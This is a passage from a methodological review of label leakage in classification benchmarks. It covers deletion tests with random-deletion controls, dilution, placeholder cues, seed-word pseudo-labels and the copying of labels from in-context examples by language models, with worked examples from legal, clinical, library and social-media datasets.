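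Some of the losses, however, may overstate how much a model relied on the names. The scoring program reads the first line of a reply and marks the reply wrong if that line contains none of the options. Even with the names in place, 56 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's replies on Czech judgment form had more than one line. If masking makes a model more likely to comment before it answers, its score will fall even if the right label comes later in the reply. The placeholder may also disturb a model or act as a new cue, and a random-deletion control would help separate these effects from the loss of the names.

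Scoring by string comparison caused larger errors in earlier releases of the benchmark. The first release counted an answer as correct if it contained the gold label, so "wyrok_uzasadnienie" was accepted when the gold label was "wyrok". Under this rule, the seven models scored 97.7 to 100 per cent on Polish judgment form, compared with 67.1 to 73.8 per cent after correction.

The second release compared the answers with option names written without accents, such as "usneseni". Five of the seven models tested at the time used the proper Czech spelling, "usnesení", and the program marked those answers wrong. This made their scores on Czech judgment form up to 90 points too low. Ovcharov had concluded from these scores that the models did not understand the Czech label names unless they saw solved examples. The current release withdraws that claim.

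### Statute numbers in case descriptions

Two other legal datasets have a similar problem, although their labels are numbers. A classifier receives a description of a case and must name the laws that apply to it. ILSI contains more than 66,000 cases from Indian courts, with 100 sections of the Indian Penal Code as labels. ECtHR_B contains 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights as labels.

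Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, inspected some cases at random and found gold labels in the descriptions. One Indian description mentions an arrest under "Sections 302/34 and 452", and these three sections are its gold labels. Another contains two of its three gold labels and section 506B, which is not one of them. A European description names Articles 14 and 8 but not its third gold label, Article 3.

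A string search for these datasets would need more care than one for court names. A search for a bare "34" or "3" would also match ages, dates and paragraph numbers. The program would have to look for numbers that follow "Section" or "Article", handle forms such as "302/34", and ignore numbers that refer to other laws. For instance, the description with the three sections also cites Article 226 of the Indian constitution. Because a case can have several labels, the program should output every number it accepts, and precision and recall would replace accuracy.

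Pawar and colleagues did not run such a search or count how many descriptions contain their own labels. To hide the labels, they masked every number in the text. Section numbers appear in so many forms that a program written to find only those would miss some. Masking every number also hides dates and sums of money, though the researchers expect these to matter little for the task.

With the numbers masked, their trained classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.355 on ILSI and 0.763 on ECtHR_B. The best earlier models in their comparison reached 0.389 and 0.781, but it is unclear whether those models' input included the numbers. Running one classifier on both the masked and unmasked text would show how much the numbers affect the score, but the paper reports only the masked scores.

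They argue that a real description of a case that has not yet reached a court would never include section numbers. One of their own examples casts doubt on this, because the police had already registered the offence under specific sections. A lawyer taking over such a file would have the numbers, but someone describing their own situation to a legal advice service probably would not. A classifier that relies on the numbers could work well for the lawyer and fail for the person seeking advice.

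## Deleting label words and the controls this needs

Most of the models that Ovcharov tested became less accurate when a program masked the label names in court decisions. Part of that loss may have come from the editing itself, because the edited text has gaps and may no longer be grammatical. To separate the effect of editing from the effect of losing the label words, a removal test needs a second edit that does similar damage but leaves those words in place. The usual choice is a random-deletion control, which deletes the same number of random words from the same text.

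### The steps of the test

1. List the words to delete for each label, and fix the list before looking at any results.
2. Delete every occurrence of these words, and record how many words each text lost.
3. Go back to the original text and delete as many random words from it, skipping the words on the list.
4. Run the same classifier on the original texts and on both edited versions.
5. Compare the score without the label words to the score without the random words.

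The list of words to delete can be narrow or broad. For "table tennis", it might contain only the phrase itself, or also "tennis" and "ping-pong", or even "bat" and "net". A narrow list leaves obvious traces of the name in the text. If the list is very broad, deletion removes the topic along with the name. Human readers would also fail to label the text correctly, so a lower score would be weak evidence of copying.

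It also matters which labels' words the program deletes. If it deletes only the words of the gold label, the names of the wrong labels stay in the text. The decision by the court of appeal in Montpellier would lose "appel" but keep "tribunal", which would steer a classifier that copies to the wrong answer. Deleting the names of all labels from every text avoids this, but it isn't practical for a catalogue with thousands of labels because it would remove much of the vocabulary.

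### Choosing the control

Much of any text is words like "the" and "of", so random deletion mostly removes words that carry little information. Label names are usually nouns, so deleting them could reduce accuracy more than deleting random words, even if the classifier treated them like any other informative noun. A stricter control deletes other nouns, or other words that influence the classifier.

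Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, added such a control to a related experiment. They combined three classifiers of mental-health posts and picked 98 posts that the combination labelled correctly although one of the three was wrong. For each post, they estimated how much each word contributed to each classifier's output. The table gives the share of posts that the combination still labelled correctly once five words were deleted from them.

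| Words deleted | Still correct |
|---|---|
| Five random words | 88% |
| Five words that mattered to all three classifiers | 86% |
| Five words that mattered very differently to the right and the wrong classifiers | 42% |

The second row makes it less likely that deleting any five influential words would have had the effect in the third row. Boulila and colleagues concede that the words deleted in the third row may still have been the most informative in the post.

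The control can also raise or lower the score by a large amount. In *The Divergence Hypothesis*, Hassan (2026) tested classifiers that detect stress from grammar and writing style. Scrambling the grammar of Reddit posts, meant as a destructive control, raised one classifier's macro-F1 from 0.690 to 0.739. The same edit lowered the classifier's score on Twitter posts from 0.690 to 0.628. Skipping the control on the assumption that it makes no difference risks an error of several points.

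### The estimate

The effect of the label words is the loss from deleting them minus the loss from deleting random words. The original score cancels out:

effect = (S_original − S_label) − (S_original − S_random) = S_random − S_label

Here S_label is the score without the label words and S_random the score without the random words. Suppose 400 of 1,000 texts contain words from the list, and a classifier gets these results:

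| Texts | Original | Random words deleted | Label words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 with label words | 340 correct (85%) | 332 correct (83%) | 260 correct (65%) |
| 600 without label words | 460 correct (77%) | 460 correct (77%) | 460 correct (77%) |
| All 1,000 | 800 correct (80%) | 792 correct (79.2%) | 720 correct (72%) |

The effect is 79.2 − 72 = 7.2 points. A single random deletion may happen to remove important words, so repeating step 3 several times and averaging the scores is better. The bootstrap gives an interval for the effect, provided each draw keeps all versions of a text together.

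### Dilution

All the changes in the example occur in the 400 texts that contain label words. The other 600 lose no words in either edit, so a classifier that always gives the same output for the same input labels them identically in all three runs. For accuracy this gives a simple relation:

overall effect = share of texts affected × effect among the affected texts

In the example, 40 per cent of the texts contain label words and the effect on those texts is 18 points, so the overall effect is 0.4 × 18 = 7.2 points. If only 5 per cent of the texts contained label words, the same classifier would show an overall effect of 0.9 points. This dilution makes it easy to conclude wrongly that the classifier doesn't depend on the label words.

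Shahid and Iqbal (2026) report an extreme case in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*. They predicted five chest X-ray findings, such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and one of their classifiers used only the indication, a short note on why a doctor requested the examination. Its AUROC was 0.749 both before and after they masked the names of the findings. AUROC is the probability that a random case with the finding gets a higher score than a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The names occurred in only seven of the 1,349 notes in the test set, so copying them cannot account for much of the 0.749, but the result does not show whether the classifier would copy a name if it were there.

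A removal test should report the share of texts changed by the deletion and the effect on those texts. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives the effect on the changed texts exactly for accuracy, but only roughly for macro-F1, which averages over classes instead of texts. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 texts in four classes perfectly, and one class has only 10 texts. If deletion makes the classifier miss 5 of those 10, accuracy falls by half a percentage point, but macro-F1 falls by about 8 points because the small class's F1 drops from 1 to 0.67.

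### A full removal test on library subjects

In *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) ran the test with both edits on three collections. SHELF is a benchmark for library cataloguing. It contains 62,899 documents written by 25 language models, each document to a specified subject, genre and set of topics. The main task is to assign each document to one of 21 Library of Congress subject classes.

A model that receives a specification may repeat its words in the text. Bommarito first measured the gold match rate, which for this task is the share of documents that contain the exact name of their own subject class. The same program was then run on 3,016 human-written passages from Project Gutenberg, a collection of free e-books. The rate was 19.1 per cent in the generated SHELF texts and 6.1 per cent in the Gutenberg passages when every text was cut to its first 200 words, and 23.4 and 9.0 per cent in the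 full texts. Some human-written texts also name their subject, but the generated ones do so about three times as often at equal length.

The deletion used a much broader word list than the count did. From each document, the program removed the names of that document's subject class, topics and genre, the plurals of those names, and every word of at least five letters in them. This affected 86.3 per cent of the documents, and the average document lost 9.13 words. The control removed the same number of randomly chosen words from each document.

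Bommarito ran 21 models on these texts, most of them encoders combined with a simple trained classifier that predicts the subject. The average macro-F1 of the 21 models was 0.798 on the original texts, 0.797 without the random words and 0.764 without the label words. Deleting the label words therefore lowered the score by 3.3 points more than deleting random words did, and shortening the texts had almost no effect.

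That figure probably overstates the effect of the subject names alone, because the list also contained topics and genres. A document about farming might lose the word "conservation" because it is part of a topic, even though it isn't the name of the class. On the other hand, the deletion left the names of the wrong classes in place.

The label words also explain little of why SHELF is so easy. The models scored 36.6 points higher on SHELF than on the Gutenberg passages before deletion, and still scored 34.4 points higher after it.

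Deleting the label words barely changed the order of the models. The rank correlation between scores on the original and edited texts was 0.987, where 1 means the same order, and random deletion left the order unchanged. A library choosing an encoder by its original score would have made much the same choice without the label words. Masking revealed gaps on two of Ovcharov's tasks between models that had all scored close to 100 per cent, whereas scores on SHELF already ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 on the original texts.

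### The same deletion on three collections

Bommarito repeated the test on the Gutenberg passages and on 4,924 English records from LCSHBench, a benchmark built from the catalogues of three university libraries. The last column of the table shows the effect divided by the share of affected texts.

| Collection | Original | Random words deleted | Label words deleted | Effect | Texts affected | Effect divided by share |
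|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | 0.7978 | 0.7974 | 0.7641 | 3.3 points | 86.3% | 3.9 points |
| Gutenberg | 0.4318 | 0.4325 | 0.4203 | 1.2 points | 52.3% | 2.3 points |
| LCSHBench | 0.5248 | 0.5264 | 0.5012 | 2.5 points | 24.1% | 10.5 points |

SHELF has the largest overall effect, but LCSHBench has by far the largest after adjusting for dilution. The last column is approximate because macro-F1 is not an average over texts and the affected texts may be concentrated in a few classes. Still, the gap between 10.5 and 3.9 is wide enough to cast doubt on any claim that generated texts depend more on label words than real ones do. Bommarito makes that claim only in comparison with Gutenberg.

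The LCSHBench result is more striking because so few words were deleted. An affected record lost 2.6 words on average, compared with 3.6 for an affected Gutenberg passage and 10.6 for an affected SHELF document. The result is probably due to the records' short length. Half of the LCSHBench records have 95 words or fewer, compared with a median of 326 for SHELF documents, so a record offers few other clues if its title loses the word that names the subject.

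### Texts that announce their label, and texts that avoid it

A heading such as "Subject: Law" states the label, so a classifier can simply copy it. But the word "law" in a sentence about a trial is a normal part of writing about the topic. A search for verbatim matches counts both, so Bommarito needed a separate check to keep documents that state their own label out of SHELF.

The first version treated any use of a label as an announcement and flagged 15 to 20 per cent of the documents, most of them wrongly. The revised version looked only for labels in headings, labels followed by a colon, and catalogue codes in brackets. It flagged 2.48 per cent of the older documents and less than 0.5 per cent of the newer ones. The high gold match rate in SHELF therefore comes mostly from labels used in ordinary sentences.

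One could also ask for texts that never use the label words, instead of deleting those words afterwards. Bommarito's instructions already described the genre without naming it, for example as "spatial representations, geographic visualizations" for maps, but they gave the models the exact topic names. Topic names appeared in the first 200 words of 45.0 per cent of the newer documents, and genre names in only 1.4 per cent.

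Also describing the topics would have required reliable descriptions, but only 382 of the 1,983 available came from the library's own notes. Most of the others came from the topic's position in the subject tree, which often gave the wrong sense. For example, the description for "Security" was about investments.

A direct instruction not to use the topic words as labels worked better. It cut the share of texts with topic names from 82.2 to 4.4 per cent for one writing model and from 61.5 to 23.1 per cent for another. But the share of texts that covered their assigned topics also fell by 11.7 points (95 per cent interval 3.4 to 19.5), based on 543 assessments by a judge that did not know which instruction had produced each text. Adding a short explanation of the topic reduced the loss to 6.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. Bommarito kept the original instructions.

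A classifier may therefore do worse on texts written this way because they are vaguer. Checking for this requires judging the texts' meaning, as in Bommarito's test, because an automatic measure of similarity between the text and the topic's name would fall as soon as the name was removed, even if the text still covered the topic.

### Placeholders that reveal the label

Researchers often replace label words with a placeholder to keep the sentence intact. The placeholder can itself become a cue, as Zhu, Li and Mao found in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026). They examined test cases for AI systems that diagnose patients. In such benchmarks, a language model often writes the patient description from hospital records that already contain the diagnosis, so the description may reveal it.

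Zhu and colleagues had a language model write summaries of emergency admissions and filter out those that stated the diagnosis. The filter rejected 34.6 per cent of the summaries, but 46.9 per cent of the rest still contained a word from the diagnosis. They then trained a simple classifier, based on the words and word pairs in a text, to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses. For each kind of edit, they trained a new classifier on edited summaries and tested it on summaries edited the same way. They repeated this with the patient histories from the hospital's discharge notes.

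| Text | Unedited | Diagnosis words replaced by a placeholder | Diagnosis words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, accuracy | 0.491 | 0.525 | 0.495 |
| Discharge histories, accuracy | 0.559 | 0.574 | 0.558 |

Replacing the diagnosis with a placeholder made it easier to predict. The gain of 3.4 points amounts to about 60 more correct diagnoses on the 1,760 test summaries. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the number and position of the placeholders show how often and where the text named the diagnosis, and that this pattern differs between groups of diagnoses. For example, if summaries of asthma cases usually name the disease three times and summaries of heart failure name it once, three placeholders are evidence for asthma.

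A classifier can learn this only if its training texts contain placeholders. Placeholders hardly affected language models that had not been trained on the edited summaries. One of these models scored 14.4 points higher on the summaries than on records from the patient's arrival when both had placeholders, and 14.8 points higher when the words were deleted from both.

Deletion avoids the problem and is the better default. If a placeholder is necessary, the control should replace the same number of random words with the same placeholder. Both versions then contain equally many placeholders, so the effect of their number largely cancels out of the estimate, although their positions will still differ.

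### Edited texts that are unlike the training data

A classifier trained on ordinary texts may fail on edited ones because its training data contained nothing like them. Boulila and colleagues had this problem with their three combined classifiers, which assign Reddit posts to anxiety, depression, schizophrenia or suicidal ideation. The labels come mostly from the forum where a post appeared, so they are not diagnoses.

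Masking words typical of the platform, such as "subreddit" and "throwaway", barely changed macro-F1, which went from 0.844 to 0.845. These words occur in 17.7 per cent of the 22,380 test posts. Also masking the names of the conditions and related words such as "antipsychotics", which occur in 45.4 per cent of the posts, lowered macro-F1 to 0.753. On unedited posts that never name a condition, macro-F1 was 0.792.

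Boulila and colleagues consider 0.792 the more informative figure, because those posts are natural text. Comparing the two lower scores supports this view. Masking condition names cannot change posts that contain none, so the fall to 0.753 must come from the other posts. The classifier seems to have scored lower on these after masking than on posts that never named a condition, which suggests that the editing itself did some of the damage. Masking the platform words did no harm, but this is weak evidence against that explanation, since those words are less common and less central to their sentences.

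The natural posts have a weakness too, because they may be harder or easier to classify for reasons unrelated to the names, as in any comparison of present and absent labels. Neither 0.753 nor 0.792 is a clean estimate of how the classifiers would do without the names, so it is best to report both.

The results by class show how much a small group can matter:

| Class | Test posts | F1, original | F1, condition names masked | Loss |
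|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 781 | 0.884 | 0.800 | 8.4 points |
| Depression | 2,432 | 0.758 | 0.711 | 4.7 points |
| Schizophrenia | 75 | 0.764 | 0.537 | 22.7 points |
| Suicidal ideation | 19,092 | 0.969 | 0.965 | 0.4 points |

Schizophrenia accounts for 0.3 per cent of the posts but 63 per cent of the fall in macro-F1. The average loss over the other three classes is 4.5 points, about half the overall fall of 9.1. The schizophrenia class has only 75 posts, so its F1 is uncertain by about 8 points either way even before masking.

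Training a new classifier on edited texts would remove the mismatch between training and test, but it would test whether a classifier can learn to do without the label words. The original classifier may still depend on them. Tests with and without retraining gave different results on the clinical summaries. Deleting the diagnosis words made no real difference to the classifier that Zhu and colleagues retrained, while four language models that were not retrained fell from 39.7 to 36.1 per cent on a subset of the same summaries. The language models may have relied more on the diagnosis words, or the retrained classifier may have learned to use other words in their place.

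### Other words that carry the answer

A classifier that relied on the label words may still lose little performance when they are deleted, because the rest of the text may be enough to predict the label, as in the French court decisions.

Shahid and Iqbal met this problem when they gave a classifier the full X-ray reports, which radiologists write after looking at the images. The labels came from running CheXbert, a program that lists the findings in a report, on the same reports. The text therefore contains everything that determined the label. In one version of the text, they masked the names of the five findings, and in another they also masked synonyms and descriptive phrases. The table adds AUPRC, which averages precision over all cut-offs for calling a case positive.

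| Report text | AUROC | AUPRC | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.979 | 0.836 | 0.753 |
| Names masked | 0.974 | 0.784 | 0.716 |
| Names, synonyms and descriptions masked | 0.973 | 0.749 | 0.657 |

The AUROC fell by less than 0.006 even with the longer list. Shahid and Iqbal note that a report also describes a finding's location, severity, change over time and treatment, and any of these can reveal the finding. They do not know which phrases the classifier used, and they conclude only that their two lists removed a limited part of the information. This leaves open whether a better list would remove more.

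AUROC alone would understate the loss because it is insensitive when positive cases are rare. Only 36 of the 1,349 test cases have consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung). Suppose a classifier gave its 36 highest scores to cases without consolidation and the next 36 to the cases with it. Each true case would still outrank 1,277 of the 1,313 negatives, for an AUROC of 0.973. But the top 36 would all be wrong, and the AUPRC would be about 0.31. On the masked reports, AUPRC fell by up to 8.6 points and macro-F1 by almost 10.

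A report can also contain a label word without having that label. Deleting the words on the shorter list changed 8,888 of the 15,000 reports in the study, but CheXbert assigned only 5,011 positive labels across all the reports. At least 3,877 reports therefore named one of the findings without having any of the five labels, probably in phrases such as "no pleural effusion". A classifier that copied names would do badly on these reports, and deleting the name from such a phrase removes evidence against the label.

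Zhu and colleagues deleted the diagnosis words and words about tests, treatment, the hospital stay and the patient's history, one class at a time. Each deletion changed the accuracy of the retrained classifier by less than one point. When they deleted all the classes together, accuracy was still 0.499, far above the 0.358 of a classifier given only the patient's main complaint.

The words with the most weight in their classifier were mostly symptoms, synonyms and abbreviations. "Melena", the medical term for black stools, pointed to bleeding in the gut, and "pe" to pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. An abbreviation like "pe" is close to a copy of the label, and a longer list of words to delete would include it. But melena is a symptom, and a doctor would also infer gut bleeding from it, so no word list can show whether a classifier that uses "melena" is matching words or reasoning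 about the patient.

### Deleting in stages

Deleting progressively broader lists of words shows which kind of word a classifier depends on. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *MATCHA* with posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. Their classifiers used word frequencies to separate users linked to one of seven mental disorders from a control group. One set of posts came from forums about the disorder, and the other came from the users' own pages, where they also wrote about everyday life.

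Jin and colleagues ran each classifier on the original text, on text with disorder names masked, and on text with both disorder names and other clinical terms masked.

| Posts | Posts with a name or clinical term | Macro-F1, original | Macro-F1, names and clinical terms masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disorder forums | 19.74% | 0.953 | 0.936 |
| Users' own pages | 4.64% | 0.842 | 0.833 |

Most of the loss came from masking the names in the first stage, and masking the clinical terms in the second added little. The second stage measures only what the clinical terms contribute once the names are gone. To measure what they contribute on their own, Jin and colleagues would have had to mask them first.

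The drop in macro-F1 varied by disorder. In the forum posts, it was 4.3 points for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and 3.0 for autism, compared with an average of 1.7.

The percentages in the table cannot be used to correct these losses for dilution, because they count posts and the classifiers label users. Masking affects a user if even one of their posts mentions a term. The median user in the disorder groups has 36 posts on their own page. If 4.64 per cent of posts contained a term and the terms were spread evenly, 1 − 0.9536^36 = 82 per cent of users with 36 posts would have at least one post with a term. The true share is probably lower, because some users mention their disorder often and others never do, but it must be well above 4.64 per cent.

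The high scores after masking are also partly due to how Jin and colleagues collected the data. They found the control users by searching for everyday words such as "breakfast" and "shopping", and the other users through disorder forums. The two groups therefore write about different things, so a classifier can tell them apart by topic without recognising any sign of a disorder.

### A procedure that avoids these problems

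1. Write the word lists in stages before running any classifier. Start with the label's name and its inflections, then add synonyms and abbreviations, then related terms.
2. Count the texts that each list affects, using the same unit that the classifier labels. If there are only a handful, collect more texts that contain the words before running the test.
3. Delete the words without leaving a placeholder. Then run the string search on the edited texts to confirm that the names have gone.
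4. Make at least five random-deletion versions of each text with the same number of deleted words. Add a second control that deletes other nouns.
5. Run the unchanged classifier on all versions and report S_random − S_label with its interval, for all texts and for the affected texts alone. Give the results by class if the measure is macro-F1, and add AUPRC or F1 if it is AUROC.
6. Report the score on unedited texts that never contained the label words. If it is much higher than the score on the affected texts after deletion, the editing may have caused part of the loss.
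7. Read a sample of the texts that the classifier still labels correctly after deletion, and note which words give the label away. Have people label a sample of the edited texts too, since a text that no reader can classify is not a fair test of the classifier.

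## How training data and prompt examples teach copying

Deletion tests measure how much a classifier depends on label words, but they don't show where the dependence comes from. One source is the training data. If a program chose the training labels by searching for words, a classifier can reproduce them by finding the same words. Language models can also pick up labels from the solved examples in a prompt.

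### Labels made by matching seed words

Seed matching takes less work than labelling training texts by hand. A user picks a few seed words for each class, and a program gives each text the class whose seed words appear in it most often. A seed word can be the label's name or a related word, such as "mac" for computers.

The results are called pseudo-labels, and many are wrong. *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art* (Dong, Wang and Shang, 2023) gives examples from a collection of newsgroup posts. The program labelled a post about pointless options in cars "Computer" because it mentioned power windows, and "windows" was a seed word. It labelled a post about a circuit judge's order against anti-abortion pickets "Science" because of the word "circuit". Across six datasets, 11 to 32 per cent of the pseudo-labels were wrong.

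A classifier can fit such labels perfectly, including the wrong ones, by learning the seed words. Recognising that the first post is about cars would increase the classifier's training loss, because the post's pseudo-label is "Computer".

### The same error rate without the matching rule

A common way to remove wrong pseudo-labels is to train a classifier on all of them and keep the half to which it gives the highest probability. This works only if the classifier gives wrong labels lower probabilities than right ones. Dong and colleagues found that these probabilities were a poor guide to which labels were wrong when the labels came from seed matching.

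To find out whether the number of errors was to blame, the researchers made a second set of labels for the same texts. They started from the true labels and flipped some at random, with the same overall error rate, error rate in each class and rate of confusion between any two classes as in seed matching. For example, if seed matching had mislabelled 10 per cent of the sports posts as "Computer", so did the random flips, but in posts chosen by chance. A classifier trained on the flipped labels had reliable confidence, and the labels it was most sure of contained few errors.

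The number of errors therefore cannot explain the difference. Randomly mislabelled posts share no word that distinguishes them from correctly labelled ones, so the classifier learns from the correct majority and gives the wrong labels a low probability. After seed matching, the mislabelled posts contain the same seed words as the real computer posts, and the classifier gives the labels of both a high probability.

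One other possible explanation for the result is that seed matching makes its errors on borderline texts, such as a post that is partly about computers, whereas random flips also mislabel clear cases. Deleting the seed words tests this explanation because the rest of each text and the wrong labels stay the same.

### Deleting the seed words

The first remedy deletes the seed words of each text's pseudo-label before training the filtering classifier. The car post keeps its wrong label but loses "windows". The remaining text is about seats and cruise control, and little in it would lead the classifier to predict "Computer". The selected labels contained fewer errors than before, regardless of what share Dong and colleagues kept. Borderline texts therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

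Unlike the deletion tests described earlier, which edit the texts that a finished classifier has to label, this remedy edits the training texts.

### Deleting most words at random

When the list of seed words is lost or confidential, a second remedy is to delete most of the words in each training text at random, which will usually remove the seed words too.

Suppose each word is deleted independently with probability p. A text has n_s seed words and n_c words that indicate its true class. The probability that all the seed words disappear is p^(n_s). The probability that all the useful words disappear is p^(n_c), so at least one survives with probability 1 − p^(n_c). Multiplying the two gives the chance of a text with no seed word and at least one useful word:

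r = p^(n_s) × (1 − p^(n_c))

For AGNews, a collection of short news texts, Dong and colleagues assume one seed word and 27 useful words. With p = 0.9,

r = 0.9 × (1 − 0.9^27) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.058) = 0.85.

Setting the derivative of r to zero gives the best deletion rate:

p* = (n_s / (n_s + n_c))^(1/n_c)

This is 0.88 for AGNews. For *New York Times* articles, which have over 460 useful words, it is 0.987, so only about 12 words of a typical 940-word article remain.

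The count of useful words is on the high side, because it includes every word except very common ones such as "the". If only five of the 27 words in an AGNews text indicated the class, r would be 0.9 × (1 − 0.9^5) = 0.37. But in the experiments, performance peaked at deletion rates of about 0.9 or more, as the formula predicts.

Heavy deletion could also help by making the training texts more varied. Dong and colleagues checked this by deleting words at random but always keeping the seeds. The results were clearly worse, even though each text kept only one or two more words. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from deleting the seed words.

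### Results on six datasets

The table gives the macro-F1 of the final classifiers in per cent. The last column shows the score with a perfect filter, which would keep only the correct pseudo-labels.

| Dataset | Wrong pseudo-labels | No filter | Ordinary filter | Seed words deleted | Random words deleted | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews, 4 classes | 16.3% | 83.9 | 82.0 | 84.2 | 86.1 | 86.2 |
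| Newsgroups, 5 classes | 12.5% | 80.1 | 80.0 | 86.1 | 84.8 | 90.6 |
| *New York Times*, 5 classes | 11.5% | 78.4 | 79.1 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 93.9 |
| Newsgroups, 17 classes | 25.7% | 69.0 | 66.6 | 75.0 | 76.8 | 81.1 |
| *New York Times*, 26 classes | 31.8% | 68.7 | 58.6 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 92.0 |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 28.4% | 71.3 | 72.0 | 70.3 | 73.4 | 79.6 |

The ordinary filter lowered the score most on the *New York Times* articles with 26 classes, by 10 points. Dong and colleagues report a gain of about 20 points on this dataset, but they measure it against the ordinary filter. Compared with no filter, both remedies gained about 11 points.

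On the film reviews, deleting the seed words did not help. Random deletion gained 2 points, less than its results varied between training runs. Only 990 of the 10,662 reviews had a pseudo-label, so there was little to train on.

Random deletion also brought no significant gain with X-Class, which assigns pseudo-labels by comparing vectors instead of matching words. This fits the explanation, since X-Class has no seed words to delete.

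### Copying labels from examples in a prompt

A prompt for a language model often contains a few solved examples, each a text followed by its label. The model can use them without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. It may learn the task from the examples or repeat one of their labels.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) measured such repetition in GPT-3, using LAMA, the fact test described earlier, with four solved examples in each prompt. The smallest version of GPT-3 tested repeated one of the four example answers in 50.2 per cent of cases, although a repeat would have been correct in only 24.7 per cent. At least a quarter of its answers were therefore wrong repeats. The 50.2 and 24.7 per cent figures correspond to a copy rate and a gold match rate, but compare against the example answers instead of the input text.

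GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the examples or near the end of the prompt. In a sentiment task, three positive examples followed by one negative example led it to answer "Negative" nearly 90 per cent of the time, so here the last position outweighed frequency. Reordering the same four examples could move accuracy from 54 to 93 per cent.

A simple check for this kind of bias is to replace the text with "N/A". With one prompt, GPT-3 then gave "Positive" a probability of 0.618 and "Negative" 0.382. This preference must come from the prompt and the label words, because there was no review. Zhao and colleagues correct for the bias by dividing each label's probability by its "N/A" value. For a review with probabilities of 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative", this gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the answer changes to "Negative".

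In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) put an exact copy of the test review among the prompt examples. When the copy had the right label, the language model GPT-J gave that label in 90.8 per cent of cases. When the copy had the wrong label, GPT-J still repeated it in 73.9 per cent. For the larger GPT-NeoX, the figures were 94.2 and 81.7 per cent.

GPT-J failed to repeat the right label from the prompt for 9.2 per cent of reviews and the wrong label for 26.1 per cent. If both figures come from the same reviews, it repeated the label in both cases for at least 64.7 per cent of them. This is strong evidence of copying, but copying is not necessarily a fault, since a user who labels a text in the prompt may want the same label for an identical text.

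Copying does more harm when the examples are similar to the test text and their labels are unreliable. Lyu and colleagues retrieved sentences similar to each test text and gave them random labels. GPT-J's average score on six datasets fell from 61.0 per cent without examples to 58.5 with them. It rose to 65.8 when they instead used the sentences next to the retrieved ones and replaced the example labels with synonyms of the answer choices, such as "good" for "great".

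A model may copy the most frequent label in its prompt examples. In *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), six open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters had to decide, for instance, whether "barks, fetches sticks" describes a dog or a cat. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", the models recognised at most 12 per cent of the dogs, compared with 51 to 86 per cent when the labels were balanced. A single correct example at the end of the prompt raised accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent, while the same example at the start had no effect.

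Liu also used nonsense words as example labels, and the models then gave "dog" a probability below 0.2 per cent. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because a nonsense word is a reasonable answer when every example has a nonsense label.

**The most recent label.** *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) found that models that label images also tend to repeat the latest label in the prompt. Qwen2-VL-2B sorted photographs into four classes with 94 per cent accuracy. After one correctly labelled example, its accuracy fell to 43 per cent, and 83 per cent of its answers repeated the example's label. The four classes were equally common, so that label was correct for about 25 per cent of the photographs. That leaves about 58 per cent of answers as incorrect repeats, which account for essentially all of the errors. Rostami calls the share of answers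 that repeat the latest label the "copy rate", but this differs from the copy rate defined earlier.

Rostami also tested four larger, commercial models. Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 kept their accuracy as examples were added, but the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, fell from 88 to 12 per cent after four examples. Repeating the latest label would have scored about 25 per cent, so copying that label cannot be the only cause of the drop. The result comes from a single run with at most 40 images.

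A model that always gives the same label may favour that word regardless of the examples, rather than copy it from them. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on balanced examples. When the two labels were "circle" and "square", the models answered "circle" more than 80 per cent of the time in 170 of 172 test conditions. They favoured "circle" even without examples. It is therefore worth running the model without examples before attributing a constant answer to the examples.

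### Shuffled, exchanged and made-up labels

A model given correctly labelled examples can answer correctly because it learned the task from them or because it already knew what the label names mean. Changing the example labels distinguishes these explanations. The table shows the expected accuracy with two equally common classes and balanced examples in random order.

| Labels in the examples | Answer counted as correct | Model ignores the example labels | Model repeats the last label | Model learns from the examples |
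|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True label | High | About 50% | High |
| Shuffled at random | True label | High | About 50% | Lower, because there is no pattern to learn |
| Exchanged, so that "positive" means negative | Exchanged label | Low | About 50% | High |
| Made-up, such as "foo" and "bar" | Made-up label | About 50% | About 50% | High |

A model that repeats the last example's label has the same accuracy as one that guesses. Telling them apart requires counting how often the answer matches that label, which happens about half the time with guessing and every time with repeating.

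*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), the best-known test with shuffled labels, found that random labels lowered performance only slightly, and concluded that models use the examples mainly for the set of possible labels, the kind of text and the format. But Lyu and colleagues found that random labels did much more damage when the examples were similar to the test text, as one would expect if the model copies the label of the most similar example.

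Results with exchanged labels are more mixed. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), the accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent against the true labels, so it mostly followed the exchange. The accuracy of small models hardly changed. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. On film reviews, eight examples with exchanged labels lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the true labels from 92.5 to 47.4 per cent.

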